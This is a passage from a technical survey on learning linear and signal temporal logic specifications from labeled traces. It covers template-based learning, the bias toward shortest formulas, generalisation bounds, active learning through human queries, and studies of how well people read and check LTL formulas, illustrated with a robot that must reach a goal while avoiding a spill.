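The gap and lap-time clauses do not apply while a safety car or yellow flag slows the race. The thresholds are loose, and every car on a 20-car grid satisfies the grid clause. The clauses therefore matter mainly through their margins, which are larger for a car that starts nearer the front. To make the margins comparable, the researchers scaled every signal and threshold to between 0 and 1 within each year.

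They compared this formula with one that omits the lap-time clause. For each version, the mixed-integer program started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and ran for up to four hours, with a penalty on large weights. As a baseline, they repeated the random sampling 1,000 times. The table shows the percentage of car pairs ordered correctly, with the standard deviation for the random-sampling baseline.

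| Formula | Method | Finishers only, training | Finishers only, test | With retirements, training | With retirements, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five clauses | sampling | 86.7 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 2.6 | 81.2 ± 0.8 | 78.8 ± 10.4 |
| all five clauses | program | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| no lap-time clause | sampling | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 78.9 ± 10.0 |
| no lap-time clause | program | 93.9 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

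When cars that retired or never started are included (the last two columns), dropping the lap-time clause raised the program's training accuracy from 85.3% to 90.2% but cut its test accuracy from 85.3% to 64.7%. Choosing between the formulas by training accuracy would have meant picking the one that did much worse on the new race. Karagulle and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting and suggest a larger penalty on the weights or a more representative formula.

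Something besides the template probably contributed to the drop. Random sampling gave almost the same test accuracy with and without the lap-time clause, and its results varied by about ten points from run to run. The program's 64.7% is about 1.4 standard deviations below the sampling average, so the particular weights the solver returned may explain part of the drop. The test is also a single race, in which twenty cars form 190 pairs, and the difference between the two formulas is 39 pairs.

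The gain in training accuracy is also surprising, because the five-clause formula can imitate the shorter one for cars that satisfy the lap-time clause. A very large weight on that clause stops it from deciding an "and" when it is satisfied. The five-clause formula's lower training score suggests that the time limit, the penalty on large weights or cars that violated the clause held it back.

### The case for and against templates

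A template that allows fewer formulas needs less data, which helps only if it contains the right formula. Suppose a template contains 1,000 wrong formulas, each of which misclassifies 5% of the traces a designer might collect. Each one fits all of 100 random labeled traces with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so on average about six remain. With 10,000 wrong formulas, about 59 remain, and reducing that to six takes about 45 more traces.

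Templates also make some searches feasible. Shah and colleagues compared their method with TempLogIn, a tool that searches combinations of parametric STL clauses. With three clauses, TempLogIn took 33 minutes and found none of the temporal behaviours that their template describes. With five or ten clauses, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Experts can also build their knowledge into the template. If an engineer includes G ¬s as a fixed clause, every learned formula forbids the spill, regardless of the labels. In weighted formulas, the sign guarantee also keeps people's preferences from overriding the clause.

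The main argument against templates is that someone has to know the right shape for the formula beforehand. Karagulle and colleagues name the need for expert-written formulas as the main limitation of their method, and *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* makes the same objection to templates in general. But tools that learn without a template often describe a smooth path with a clumsy series of boxes.

Experts who write a template from memory may also leave out rules that seem obvious. In the object-placement study, participants wrote down the rules they had followed, both in their own words and in the formal language. For 74% of participants, the learner inferred from their demonstrations that red objects lie inside the box, and for 88% it inferred the same about green objects. At most 3% of participants wrote down either rule.

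Rerunning the learner with a looser template, as Cuellar and colleagues did, takes more computing time but no new labels. If the result changes, the original template was affecting it, but an unchanged result is only weak evidence for the template, since both versions may exclude the same formulas.

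## Why prefer the shortest formula, and what does that do to the result?

Several formulas in a template usually fit the labeled traces, and most learners return the shortest. For the robot's four traces, the shortest is ¬s U g, but the designer more plausibly wants F g ∧ G ¬s. The table lists every consistent formula with fewer than five nodes, followed by F g ∧ G ¬s, and shows whether each of four runs outside the data satisfies each formula. The formulas use X, F, G, U, ∧ and ∨, with negation only on propositions.

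| Formula | Size | (∅, g, s) | (g, s, ∅) | (∅, s, g) | (g, ∅, ∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬s U g | 3 | good | good | bad | good |
| ¬s ∧ F g | 4 | good | good | good | good |
| (G ¬s) U g | 4 | bad | good | bad | good |
| ¬s U X g | 4 | good | bad | good | bad |
| F g ∧ G ¬s | 5 | bad | bad | bad | good |

The robot enters the spill in the first three runs, and each of the shorter formulas accepts at least one of them. The only spill in the labeled traces comes at moment 0, so a formula can fit the labels without covering later spills. Adding G to ¬s ∧ F g makes the formula one node longer and doesn't exclude any more traces in the data.

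Short formulas can also be too strict. For example, ¬s U X g rejects (g, ∅, ∅), where the robot starts at the goal and never touches the spill. If every good run had started at the goal and every bad run had never reached it, the shortest formula would be g ("start at the goal") rather than F g ("eventually reach the goal").

More good traces may not make the learned formula more informative. Zhang and colleagues describe an analyst who wants to learn the rules of a program in which two processes share a resource. From a good trace, Flie, a SAT-based tool by Neider and Gavran, can return a formula that requires only that one process begin at its first line. Every run of the program begins that way, so no further good trace would rule the formula out.

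### Reasons for preferring short formulas

Preferring short formulas rules out the formula that lists where each good trace first differs from each bad one. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) gives the size of such a formula as on the order of the number of traces squared times the length of the longest trace, or about 400,000 nodes for 200 traces of ten moments.

Another reason is readability. Neider and Gavran believe people understand small formulas more easily than large ones. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020), which uses LTL formulas to explain neural networks, calls minimality indispensable for the same reason.

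A learner also needs some preference among formulas because labels alone cannot always identify a single one. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies when a finite set of labeled traces fits only one formula, up to logical equivalence. It shows that, on finite traces, every language that includes "until" has some formulas for which no such set exists. The same is true of every language that combines a temporal operator with "and", "or" and "not".

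Suppose the robot's intended objective is F g ∧ G ¬s, meaning that it eventually reaches the goal and never enters the spill. Let n be the number of moments in the longest labeled trace, and write Xⁿ g for "at the goal exactly n moments from now". The formula (F g ∧ G ¬s) ∨ Xⁿ g agrees with the intended one on all the data, because no labeled trace is long enough to make Xⁿ g true. On longer runs, it lets the robot drive through the spill as long as it is at the goal exactly n moments after the start.

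A preference for short formulas excludes such rivals. Only finitely many formulas over g and s are as short as the intended one, and for each of these that differs in meaning, one labeled trace is enough to rule it out. For the robot, two more labels are enough. If the designer labels (∅, g, s) bad, the shortest consistent formula becomes (G ¬s) U g, and if the designer also labels (g, s, ∅) bad, it becomes F g ∧ G ¬s. After that, no correctly labeled trace can change the answer. Ten Cate and colleagues call a set of labeled traces that fixes the answer in this way a characteristic sample, and prove that, for a suitable learner, every LTL formula has one.

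### The generalisation bound

Learning theory offers a more general argument. Fix a finite class H of formulas before seeing any data, and define a formula's error as the probability that it misclassifies a new trace. A formula with error above ε fits m independent traces with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such formula in H fits all m traces is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent formula in H has error at most

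(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

Limiting formula size makes H finite. Neider and Gavran's learner uses eight operators (¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨, → and U). With three propositions, and counting each ¬ as a node, there are 3,917,427 formulas of up to eight nodes. For an error of at most 0.1 with δ = 0.05, we need (15.18 + 3.00)/0.1, or 182 traces. Allowing a ninth node makes H about nine times as large and requires about 22 more traces. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the count treats equivalent formulas, such as F g and F F g, as different.

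The bound is useless for the robot's four traces. With two propositions and at most four nodes, the class has 378 formulas, and the bound on the error is 2.2, which is above the maximum possible error of 1.

The bound applies to every consistent formula in H, not just the shortest. Short formulas have an advantage only because there are few of them, and any other class of 3.9 million formulas chosen in advance would have the same guarantee. The bound also allows some error. Suppose that in a small share of runs the robot reaches the goal without touching the spill, then enters the spill later. The formulas ¬s U g and F g ∧ G ¬s disagree on exactly these runs. The table gives the probability that a sample contains none of them, so that ¬s U g still fits.

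| Share of runs with a spill after arrival | 20 traces | 182 traces | 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1% | 82% | 16% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 83% | 37% |

If one run in a thousand has a late spill, 182 traces will probably leave the learner with ¬s U g. That formula's error is 0.1%, well within the promised 10%, but it still permits the late spills that the designer wanted to forbid.

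The bound assumes that the traces are independent draws from the situations in which people will use the formula. This can fail in several ways:

- **Related traces.** If the 182 traces are overlapping pieces of ten long runs, the data contain little more evidence than ten traces. With m = 10 the bound is 1.8, which is no guarantee at all.
- **Selective recording.** If the recorder stops when the robot arrives, no trace can show a later spill. The two formulas then agree on every recording, however many there are. The bound holds for recordings of this kind but not for the robot's full runs.
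- **A change in behaviour.** A planner that uses ¬s U g as its objective chooses new runs. If the quickest way back from the goal crosses the spill, a late spill could go from one run in a thousand to every run.

### What counts as short

Counting tree nodes and counting distinct subformulas can rank two formulas in opposite orders. An example is the robot's objective and F(g ∧ X F g), which means "visit the goal at two different moments".

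| Formula | Tree nodes, with ¬s as one | Distinct subformulas, with s and ¬s as two |
|---|---|---|
| F g ∧ G ¬s | 5 | 6 |
| F(g ∧ X F g) | 6 | 5 |

The first column uses Roy and Huang's counting rule, and the second uses Neider and Gavran's. If these were the only candidates left, the choice of counting rule would decide whether the learned objective mentions the spill.

When a formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas, a repeated subformula counts only once. Neider and Roy point out that a formula's tree can be exponentially larger than this number. For example, starting with φ = g and replacing φ with X φ ∧ F φ ten times gives a formula with 31 distinct subformulas but 4,093 tree nodes. Zhang and colleagues note that this way of counting can make a learner less useful for some problems, and their tool lets the user switch off the sharing of repeated subformulas.

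A formula's size also depends on which operators the language treats as basic. Some tools include "weak until", written W, which does not require its right-hand side ever to come true. If ¬s counts as one node, ¬s W g has three nodes, while the equivalent formula without W, (¬s U g) ∨ G ¬s, has six. If a language has only X and U as temporal operators, F g becomes "true U g" and G ¬s becomes ¬(true U s). Counting each ¬ as a separate node, the robot's objective then grows from six nodes to eight, while ¬s U g stays at four.

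The choice of propositions also affects the result. Suppose the robot's sensor distinguishes water (w) from oil (o). The safety condition becomes G(¬w ∧ ¬o), which is two nodes longer than G ¬s. If every spill in the data was water, the shortest consistent formula is ¬w U g, which places no restriction on oil.

### How often is the shortest formula the intended one?

The main tool papers do not report a recovery rate for different sample sizes, but some of their results are relevant. In Neider and Gavran's tests of their decision-tree method, trees built from subsets of size 3 had 3.05 test formulas on average, compared with 1.47 for size 6 and 1.2 for size 10. When a tree has only one test, a formula learned from a small subset classifies the whole sample correctly. Neider and Gavran also noticed that one of the learned formulas was often the one that had generated the data. The generating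 formulas were common, mostly short patterns, so they were relatively easy to recover.

Raha and colleagues report that when a program draws traces at random and labels them with a known formula, a much smaller formula can often separate the positive traces from the negative ones. They therefore generated their traces from an automaton built from the formula. On samples of 200 such traces from F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₅, which has 14 nodes, their tool Scarlet found this exact formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then searched for a smaller one until the 900-second time limit.

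Zhang and colleagues tested whether tools could find a formula that an expert would expect. Flie listed consistent formulas until it produced an expected one or 180 seconds had passed. Their own tool, ATLAS, also received constraints on the formula's shape.

| Task | Traces per problem | Propositions | Flie | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules for two processes sharing a resource | 12–16 | 15 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
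| rules for a voting machine | 8–19 | 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| repairing a robot arm's formula | 4–16 | 3 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| weakening a safety rule | 20–200 | 3 | 30 of 78 | 53 of 78 |

Flie's first answer was an expected formula in at most 35 of the 138 problems within the time limit, since that count can include formulas it listed later. It did best on the task with the most traces, but the tasks differ in other ways, so the number of traces may not be the reason. Some of its failures may be due to a slow search rather than a misleading short formula. Zhang and colleagues also designed these tasks to show the value of constraints.

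Learners that do not guarantee the shortest formula usually return one of similar length. In one of Raha and colleagues' benchmarks, Scarlet and two exact tools all finished on 170 samples. Scarlet's formula was as short as the exact tools' on 150 of them, and its average size was 3.21, compared with 3.07 for the exact tools. But a slightly longer formula is not necessarily closer to what the designer meant, as ¬s ∧ F g shows for the robot.

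Scarlet's greedy search uses a score that balances fit against size:

score(φ) = number of traces classified correctly / (√|φ| + 1)

On the robot's data, ¬s classifies three traces correctly and scores 3/2 = 1.5, while the consistent formulas ¬s ∧ F g and F g ∧ G ¬s score 1.33 and 1.24. In its exact mode, Scarlet returns only consistent formulas, so the score just guides its search. If we used the score to choose the answer, more data of the same kind would not help, because ten copies of each trace would multiply every score by ten and leave the order unchanged.

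### Other ways to choose

A simple change is to give some operators more weight. If "until" weighs more than two nodes and everything else weighs one, ¬s ∧ F g replaces ¬s U g as the consistent formula with the lowest total weight, and it is worse. For F g ∧ G ¬s to have the lowest weight, "until" has to weigh more than three nodes, and a proposition outside any temporal operator has to carry an extra weight of more than one. A designer could hardly choose these weights without already knowing the intended formula.

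Zhang and colleagues' constrained LTL learning lets users state what they want more directly, by writing conditions on the formula's syntax tree in first-order logic and listing objectives in order of priority. For the two processes, the analyst asks for a formula G φ, where φ has no temporal operators and mentions the shared resource as often as possible, and makes shortness a lower priority. ATLAS returns "the two processes never use the resource at the same time".

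The wording of a constraint can change which formula is learned. If the robot's designer requires the formula to contain G ¬s, the shortest consistent formula is (G ¬s) U g, which still accepts the trace (g, s, ∅). If the designer requires G ¬s to be one side of an "and" at the top level of the formula, the result is F g ∧ G ¬s, but the designer has then written half of the formula by hand. Zhang and colleagues say that ATLAS is mainly for experts and tool builders.

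ATLAS can also choose the formula closest to an existing one. In the robot-arm task, the designer starts with F green ∧ G ¬red, "reach the green region and never enter the red one", and then decides that the arm must also visit a blue region. ATLAS keeps as much of the old syntax tree as it can, then minimises size, and learns F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue. This preference keeps the safety condition in the formula even if no new trace tests it, as long as the data do not contradict it.

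ten Cate and colleagues propose richer examples, in which one label covers a whole pattern of traces. Three patterns are enough for the robot:

- good: any number of moments outside the spill, then a moment at the goal and outside the spill, then any number of moments outside the spill
- bad: any trace that includes a moment in the spill
- bad: any trace that never reaches the goal

Every finite trace matches at least one of the three labeled patterns, so only formulas equivalent to F g ∧ G ¬s fit all the labels, and preferring the shortest formula no longer affects which rule is learned. But each label now covers infinitely many runs, so anyone who can give all three correctly already knows the rule.

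Some methods choose the strictest formula or put a prior on formulas instead of preferring the shortest. A learner can also return several candidates. ATLAS lists them in order of size unless the user sets another objective. For the voting machine, it produced two rules. One requires a voter to be in the booth when someone selects a candidate. The other allows an election official in the booth only at the password stage, a stronger requirement that experts had left implicit. On the robot's four traces, the intended formula would come fifth at the earliest, after the four shorter ones.

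## Which questions should a learner put to a person?

Two more labels, added to the robot's four traces, are enough for a learner to arrive at F g ∧ G ¬s if they are for the right two traces. In active learning, the program chooses which traces the person labels. It keeps a version space, the set of all formulas in a chosen class that agree with the labels so far, and looks for a distinguishing trace, which some of these formulas accept and others reject. Whichever label the person gives that trace, it rules out at least one formula.

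Suppose the version space holds the four shortest formulas that fit the robot's data, plus the one the designer intends. The table shows which of these formulas accept each of three runs the program could ask about.

| Formula | (∅, g, s) | (g, s) | (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬s U g | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| ¬s ∧ F g | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (G ¬s) U g | rejects | accepts | accepts |
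| ¬s U X g | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| F g ∧ G ¬s | rejects | rejects | accepts |

If the designer rejects (∅, g, s), only (G ¬s) U g and F g ∧ G ¬s remain. They differ on (g, s), which satisfies the first formula because a robot that starts at the goal meets the "until" condition before it reaches the spill. If the designer rejects that run too, only the intended formula, F g ∧ G ¬s, remains. Asking about (g) first would have been a poor choice, because the designer would accept it and four of the five formulas would remain. The best question splits the version space evenly, but even with such questions, singling out one of a million formulas that all differ in meaning takes about 20 labels.

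A question is also useless if the run it describes can't happen. The shortest trace that separates ¬s U g from F g ∧ G ¬s has a single moment, with the robot both at the goal and in the spill. If the spill is not at the goal, the designer can't give a sensible answer, so the program needs a model of what the robot can do.

### What each question demands

| Question | What the person has to do |
|---|---|
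| Is this run acceptable? | judge one run against the whole objective |
| Which of these two runs is better? | rank two runs, without deciding whether either is acceptable |
| Is this formula right? | understand the formula and, if it is wrong, supply a run that it misjudges |
| What is wrong here? | name the kind of fault, or state a requirement in words |

A membership query asks for a trace's label, and an equivalence query asks whether a proposed formula is correct. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, built an LTLf learner that asks only equivalence queries. It proposes a smallest formula consistent with the examples so far. If the formula is wrong, the learner adds the counterexample to its data and searches again. It learned p U q from three good and four bad traces, while the smallest sample that determines the corresponding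 automaton has 22. In their tests, the number of examples grew roughly linearly with formula size, although their proven upper bound is exponential.

In those tests, a program answered the questions by converting both formulas to automata and searching for a trace that only one accepts. A designer shown ¬s U g would have to notice unaided that it permits a spill after arrival, and anyone who can do that reliably could probably write F g ∧ G ¬s themselves.

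*Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a 2020 paper by Linard and Tůmová, uses both kinds of query for signals. The program generates signals, queries the system under test on whether each one satisfies the specification, and updates its candidate formula. A master's project proposed at KTH, *STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference*, would bring in a human expert to judge plotted signals, draw new ones and inspect a picture of all the signals the current formula allows. The expert would not have to read the formula but would still have to notice its errors.

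Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, start from a demonstration and a sentence describing the task, then ask only for labels. Their tool, LtlTalk, assumes that people stop when the task is done, so it treats every shorter beginning of the demonstration as a bad trace. From (∅, ∅, g) it would infer that (∅) and (∅, ∅) are bad, which rules out both "true" and G ¬s. The assumption would fail on the robot's other good trace, (∅, g, ∅), because LtlTalk would count (∅, g) as bad although the robot has arrived.

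LtlTalk then generates up to five formulas that fit the traces, favouring those whose symbols match words in the description. It shows the user a small simulated world in which two of the formulas give different results. When the description is "take one red item from (7,4)", the user first sees the robot take a green triangle and rejects the run, then sees it take one of two red items and accepts.

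Gavran and colleagues wrote ten tasks and ran the tool five times on each. It found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, after 2.4 questions on average. Without the description, it succeeded in 9. Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose formulas had size 5, above the tool's limit of 4. After the researchers raised the limit, the tool still missed one of these tasks. The task was to fetch an item from each of two places in any order, but the tool returned a shorter formula that fixed the order. More questions couldn't have helped, since the answers are only used to choose among candidates the tool has already generated.

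### Comparing a formula with all its rivals

Roy and Huang avoid this problem by keeping every consistent formula up to a size limit. The person only labels traces and, if able, gives hints in words. The program works as follows:

1. The person labels ten starting traces.
2. The program lists all consistent formulas, starting with the smallest size, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
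3. It picks a rival from the version space and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If none exists, the two are equivalent, and it discards the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the person labels the trace, and the program deletes every formula that the label contradicts. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. When no remaining rival leads to a question, the program adds the formulas of the next size and repeats the comparisons.

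To find a trace that distinguishes two formulas, the program first scans a pool of short traces. If none works, it builds traces one moment at a time, rewriting each formula after each moment as the condition that the rest of the trace must meet. For example, if the formulas are ¬s U g and F g ∧ G ¬s, a first moment of g turns the first into "true" and the second into G ¬s. A second moment of s leaves the first "true" and makes the second "false", so the trace (g, s) separates them. The search tries shorter traces first, and it can follow a model of the environment so that every question describes a possible run.

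Roy and Huang prove that the final hypothesis is equivalent to the intended formula. Each question removes at least one group of equivalent formulas, correct labels never remove the group containing the intended formula, and the program stops only when one group is left. With N groups, it therefore asks at most N − 1 questions after the starting traces.

The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that the search finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists, that the program compares the hypothesis with every rival, and that hints remove no candidates. The intended formula must also lie within the limits on size and on nesting of temporal operators. For the robot, a limit of four nodes would leave (G ¬s) U g as the answer. The program would never ask about (g, s), because no remaining rival within the limit would disagree about it.

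### Thirty-six targets and a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, using a program that evaluated the true formula to answer questions in place of a person. Twenty were common patterns over three propositions, with sizes from 2 to 7, and the questions could use any trace. The other 16 were tasks in four small simulated worlds: an office, a taxi and two rooms with a locked door. For these tasks, the questions used only traces that were possible in the world. Each formula was tested with five random starts, giving 100 runs for the patterns and 80 for the tasks. The size limit was always one above the size of the true formula.

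They also tried a quicker rule that compares the hypothesis with only the first three rivals and stops if none leads to a question. The table shows how many runs ended with a formula equivalent to the true one.

| Which rivals come first | Free traces, three rivals | Free traces, all rivals | Worlds, three rivals | Worlds, all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest | 92 of 100 | 100 | 40 of 80 | 80 |
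| closest in behaviour to the hypothesis | 64 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| farthest in behaviour | 100 | 100 | 41 | 80 |
| those whose trace splits the version space most evenly | 100 | 100 | 64 | 80 |

The quicker rule fails when all three rivals are equivalent to the hypothesis. Putting the closest rivals first makes this likely, and it is also common in a small world, where formulas with different meanings can agree on every possible run. In the taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent, because nobody can deliver a passenger who hasn't boarded. Comparing all rivals turned up about 300 equivalent ones per run in the worlds. Discarding them took no questions and almost no extra time, and the full comparison added at most 3.8 questions on average, so there is little reason to stop early.

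When the program compared all rivals, smallest first, it needed an average of 16.2 labels for free traces and 12.5 in the worlds, or 6.2 and 2.5 beyond the first ten. The true average number of follow-up questions in the worlds is probably higher than 2.5, because some runs there finished with only five labels in total, which suggests that repeated starting traces were counted once.

The number of labels on free traces rose from 10.6 for formulas of size 2 to 20.9 for size 7. At size 7 the program generated 3.9 million formulas on average. Halving a set that large until one formula remains takes about 22 labels, but many of the formulas were equivalent, so the true minimum is lower. The main burden is computation. Raising the limit from eight nodes to nine produced 31.4 million formulas in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

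### Why random tests miss wrong formulas

After the questions end, the program can test its hypothesis on fresh random traces that the person labels. If the labels on all P traces match the hypothesis, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P. So 60 matching labels give 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%.

Roy and Huang ran such tests on the formulas from the three-rival rule. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The tests exposed none of the 15 wrong formulas in the taxi world.

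The wrong formulas that passed did not violate the guarantee, because they disagreed with the true one on at most 0.2% of random runs, well below the 5% limit. A formula with an error of exactly 0.2% passes 60 random tests 89% of the time and 300 tests 55% of the time. Random actions seldom lead a simulated robot through a task in the order that would reveal the difference. A search for a distinguishing run looks for those cases, so one well-chosen question is more useful here than hundreds of random ones.

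### Hints in words

A person who rejects a run usually knows why, but a label doesn't record the reason. Roy and Huang's program can first ask about the type of fault, such as "Is something required missing?" or "Do any events happen in the wrong order?" If the person says yes, it asks for the requirement itself, which a person or program must then translate into a formula.

For the robot, the designer might state "never enter the spill", or G ¬s. The program can then start with formulas that reject every short trace that G ¬s rejects. Of the five formulas in the first table, only F g ∧ G ¬s qualifies, so this one statement replaces two labels. Roy and Huang call this use of a hint pruning. A milder use is ranking, where the hint only changes the order of the rival formulas.

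The table gives the results when the program compared all rivals. The simulated teacher could name a matching type of fault for 10 of the 20 free targets and 14 of the 16 targets in the worlds, and answered "unsure" for the rest.

| Hint | Free traces, correct runs | Free traces, labels | Worlds, correct runs | Worlds, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| correct type, ranking | 100 | 16.0 | 80 | 12.4 |
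| correct type, pruning | 100 | 14.6 | 80 | 10.5 |
| wrong type, ranking | 100 | 15.7 | 80 | 12.6 |
| wrong type, pruning | 74 | 13.7 | 43 | 8.8 |
| wrong stated requirement, pruning | 58 | 15.1 | not reported | not reported |

Correct pruning hints saved 10% of the labels on free traces and 16% in the worlds. The average for free traces includes the ten formulas that received no hint, so the other ten needed about three fewer labels each. Correct ranking hints barely changed the number of labels, but with the three-rival rule they raised the number of correct runs in the worlds from 40 to 64.

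Wrong pruning hints often made the program return the wrong formula, but wrong ranking hints did no harm. Suppose the designer would accept entering the spill after arrival but carelessly says "never enter the spill". Every formula the program then considers rejects every short run that enters the spill. Because the formulas agree on these runs, the program never asks the question that would expose the mistake. It widens the search only if no formula in the restricted set fits the labels. The wrong type hints also led to fewer questions, so a misled search looks more efficient than a sound one.

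A few of these failures may be harmless. In Roy and Huang's example, the program returned F G a instead of G F a, but on finite traces the two formulas differ only on the empty trace.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

The simulated teacher never mislabels a trace, but a person might, and one wrong label can permanently rule out the intended formula. If a person has an independent 5% chance of getting each label wrong, the chance that 16 labels are all correct is 44%.

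The method also hides such errors. Whichever answer a person gives to a distinguishing question, some formula still fits, so a wrong answer never produces a contradiction. If the robot's designer accepts (∅, g, s) by accident, the formulas ¬s U g, ¬s ∧ F g and ¬s U X g still fit, and the program continues. Only a redundant question would reveal the mistake. For example, all three formulas accept (∅, ∅, g, s), so the program has no reason to ask about it, but if it did and the designer rejected the run, no formula would fit. Shah and colleagues, who drop conflicting answers, propose ending with redundant questions to detect such mistakes.

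The simulated teacher also has a fixed formula from the start. A designer who has never thought about spills after arrival may make up a rule when asked, and might have made up a different one if the run had looked different. The tests took the translation of stated requirements into formulas as given, and the size limit relied on knowing the true formula's size to within one node. Roy and Huang leave human users, noisy labels and an unknown formula size to future work. *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language* has a large language model answer the membership queries instead of a person. That saves effort, but the model's answers are subject to the same doubts as a person's.

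### Choosing comparisons

A comparison is informative when the remaining candidates predict different answers. For example, the rule (x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0) from the weighted formulas, where x is clearance and y is time to spare, might have two candidate pairs of weights, (1, 3) and (3, 1). With weights (1, 3), the careful run (4, 1) scores 3 and the quick run (2, 3) scores 2. With weights (3, 1), the careful run scores 1 and the quick run scores 3. If both candidates start out equally probable, a preference for the careful run makes (1, 3) about six times as probable as (3, 1) under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Comparing (4, 4) with (3, 3) would not help distinguish the candidates, because both predict the same answer with the same confidence.

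When labels are also available, the program has to decide which kind of question to ask. Shah and colleagues give each possible question a loss, the product of its relative cost and the share of candidates it would leave:

loss = (cost of this question / cost of the dearer kind) × (candidates left / candidates now)

Suppose a label costs four times as much as a comparison and would leave 40% of the candidates, while a comparison would leave 90%. The label's loss is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and the comparison's is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the program favours the comparison. But four comparisons cost as much as one label and would leave 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the candidates, compared with the label's 40%. Looking only one question ahead may be part of the reason that mixing the two kinds of question cost more than labels alone for two of the Tomita languages.

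The program learns from experience by switching between a strategy based on the worst case and one based on the losses of earlier questions, so a person who keeps answering "I can't compare them" soon gets requests for labels instead. A second test, in which a program again gave the answers, was modelled on a car that learns how long a passenger will wait and how close to other cars it may drive. In that test, avoiding one label took about 2.4 extra comparisons.

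Karagulle and colleagues choose which comparisons to show people based on earlier answers. Their Bayesian method for weighted formulas maintains a probability for each set of weights and updates these probabilities after every answer. It computes the robustness values in advance, which keeps it practical for complicated formulas and long signals. On synthetic answers generated from known weights, it converged faster than a method that chose questions at random.

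In the driving-simulator study, participants compared ways of approaching a pedestrian crossing and ways of overtaking. The learned weights agreed with 79% of the validation answers, or 86% when only high-confidence results count. The 79% is based on only 66 answers, about 14 of which the weights predicted wrongly. The test against random questions used synthetic answers, so it doesn't measure how many questions the method saves a real person.

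## Can people check a learned formula, and does optimising it give what they wanted?

When a designer checks a learned formula such as ¬s U g, the result depends on how they read "until" (U). *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) tested how well people read and write LTL. The idea came from a robotics talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

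In one study, 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students from a later year translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. When translating into English, the researchers got 15% wrong and the two student groups 23% and 24%. When writing formulas, the researchers got 28% wrong and both student groups 47%.

Many of the reading errors concerned "until". Half of the first student group and 9 of the 11 later students read x U y as if y never had to happen. Under that reading, ¬s U g accepts (∅, ∅, ∅), a trace the robot's designer labeled bad. Others believed that x must become false when y becomes true, so they would take ¬s U g to mean that the robot has to be in the spill when it arrives.

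Greenman, Prasad and colleagues ran similar tests, three of them with finite traces (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | People | Does this trace fit the formula? | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| students taught LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| students taught LTLf, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
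| attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logic | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| the same course after the lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the groups answered different questions. The students taught LTLf had also just had a lecture on it. The researchers favoured questions that had exposed mistakes before, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on randomly chosen formulas.

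Within every group, judging whether a trace satisfied a formula was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. This supports learning algorithms that ask people for labels, although the participants judged traces against a given formula, whereas a designer judges them against an intention. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, used this research to build an automated tutor that adapts to each student's weaknesses.

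### Seeing what a formula allows

A designer who approves a formula accepts every run that satisfies it, so knowing what the symbols mean is not enough. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can judge what a formula allows. They recruited 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL rule for the blue team's plans, and had to say whether every plan that obeys the rule wins, some such plan loses, or no plan can obey it.

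Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rules in the pool were sound, so always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%.

Siu and colleagues showed the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

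Participants usually recognised a sound rule, but when a rule allowed a losing plan, they missed it more often than not. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A designer could make the same mistake with ¬s U g, approving it after picturing the robot going round the spill to the goal and seeing that the formula allows this.

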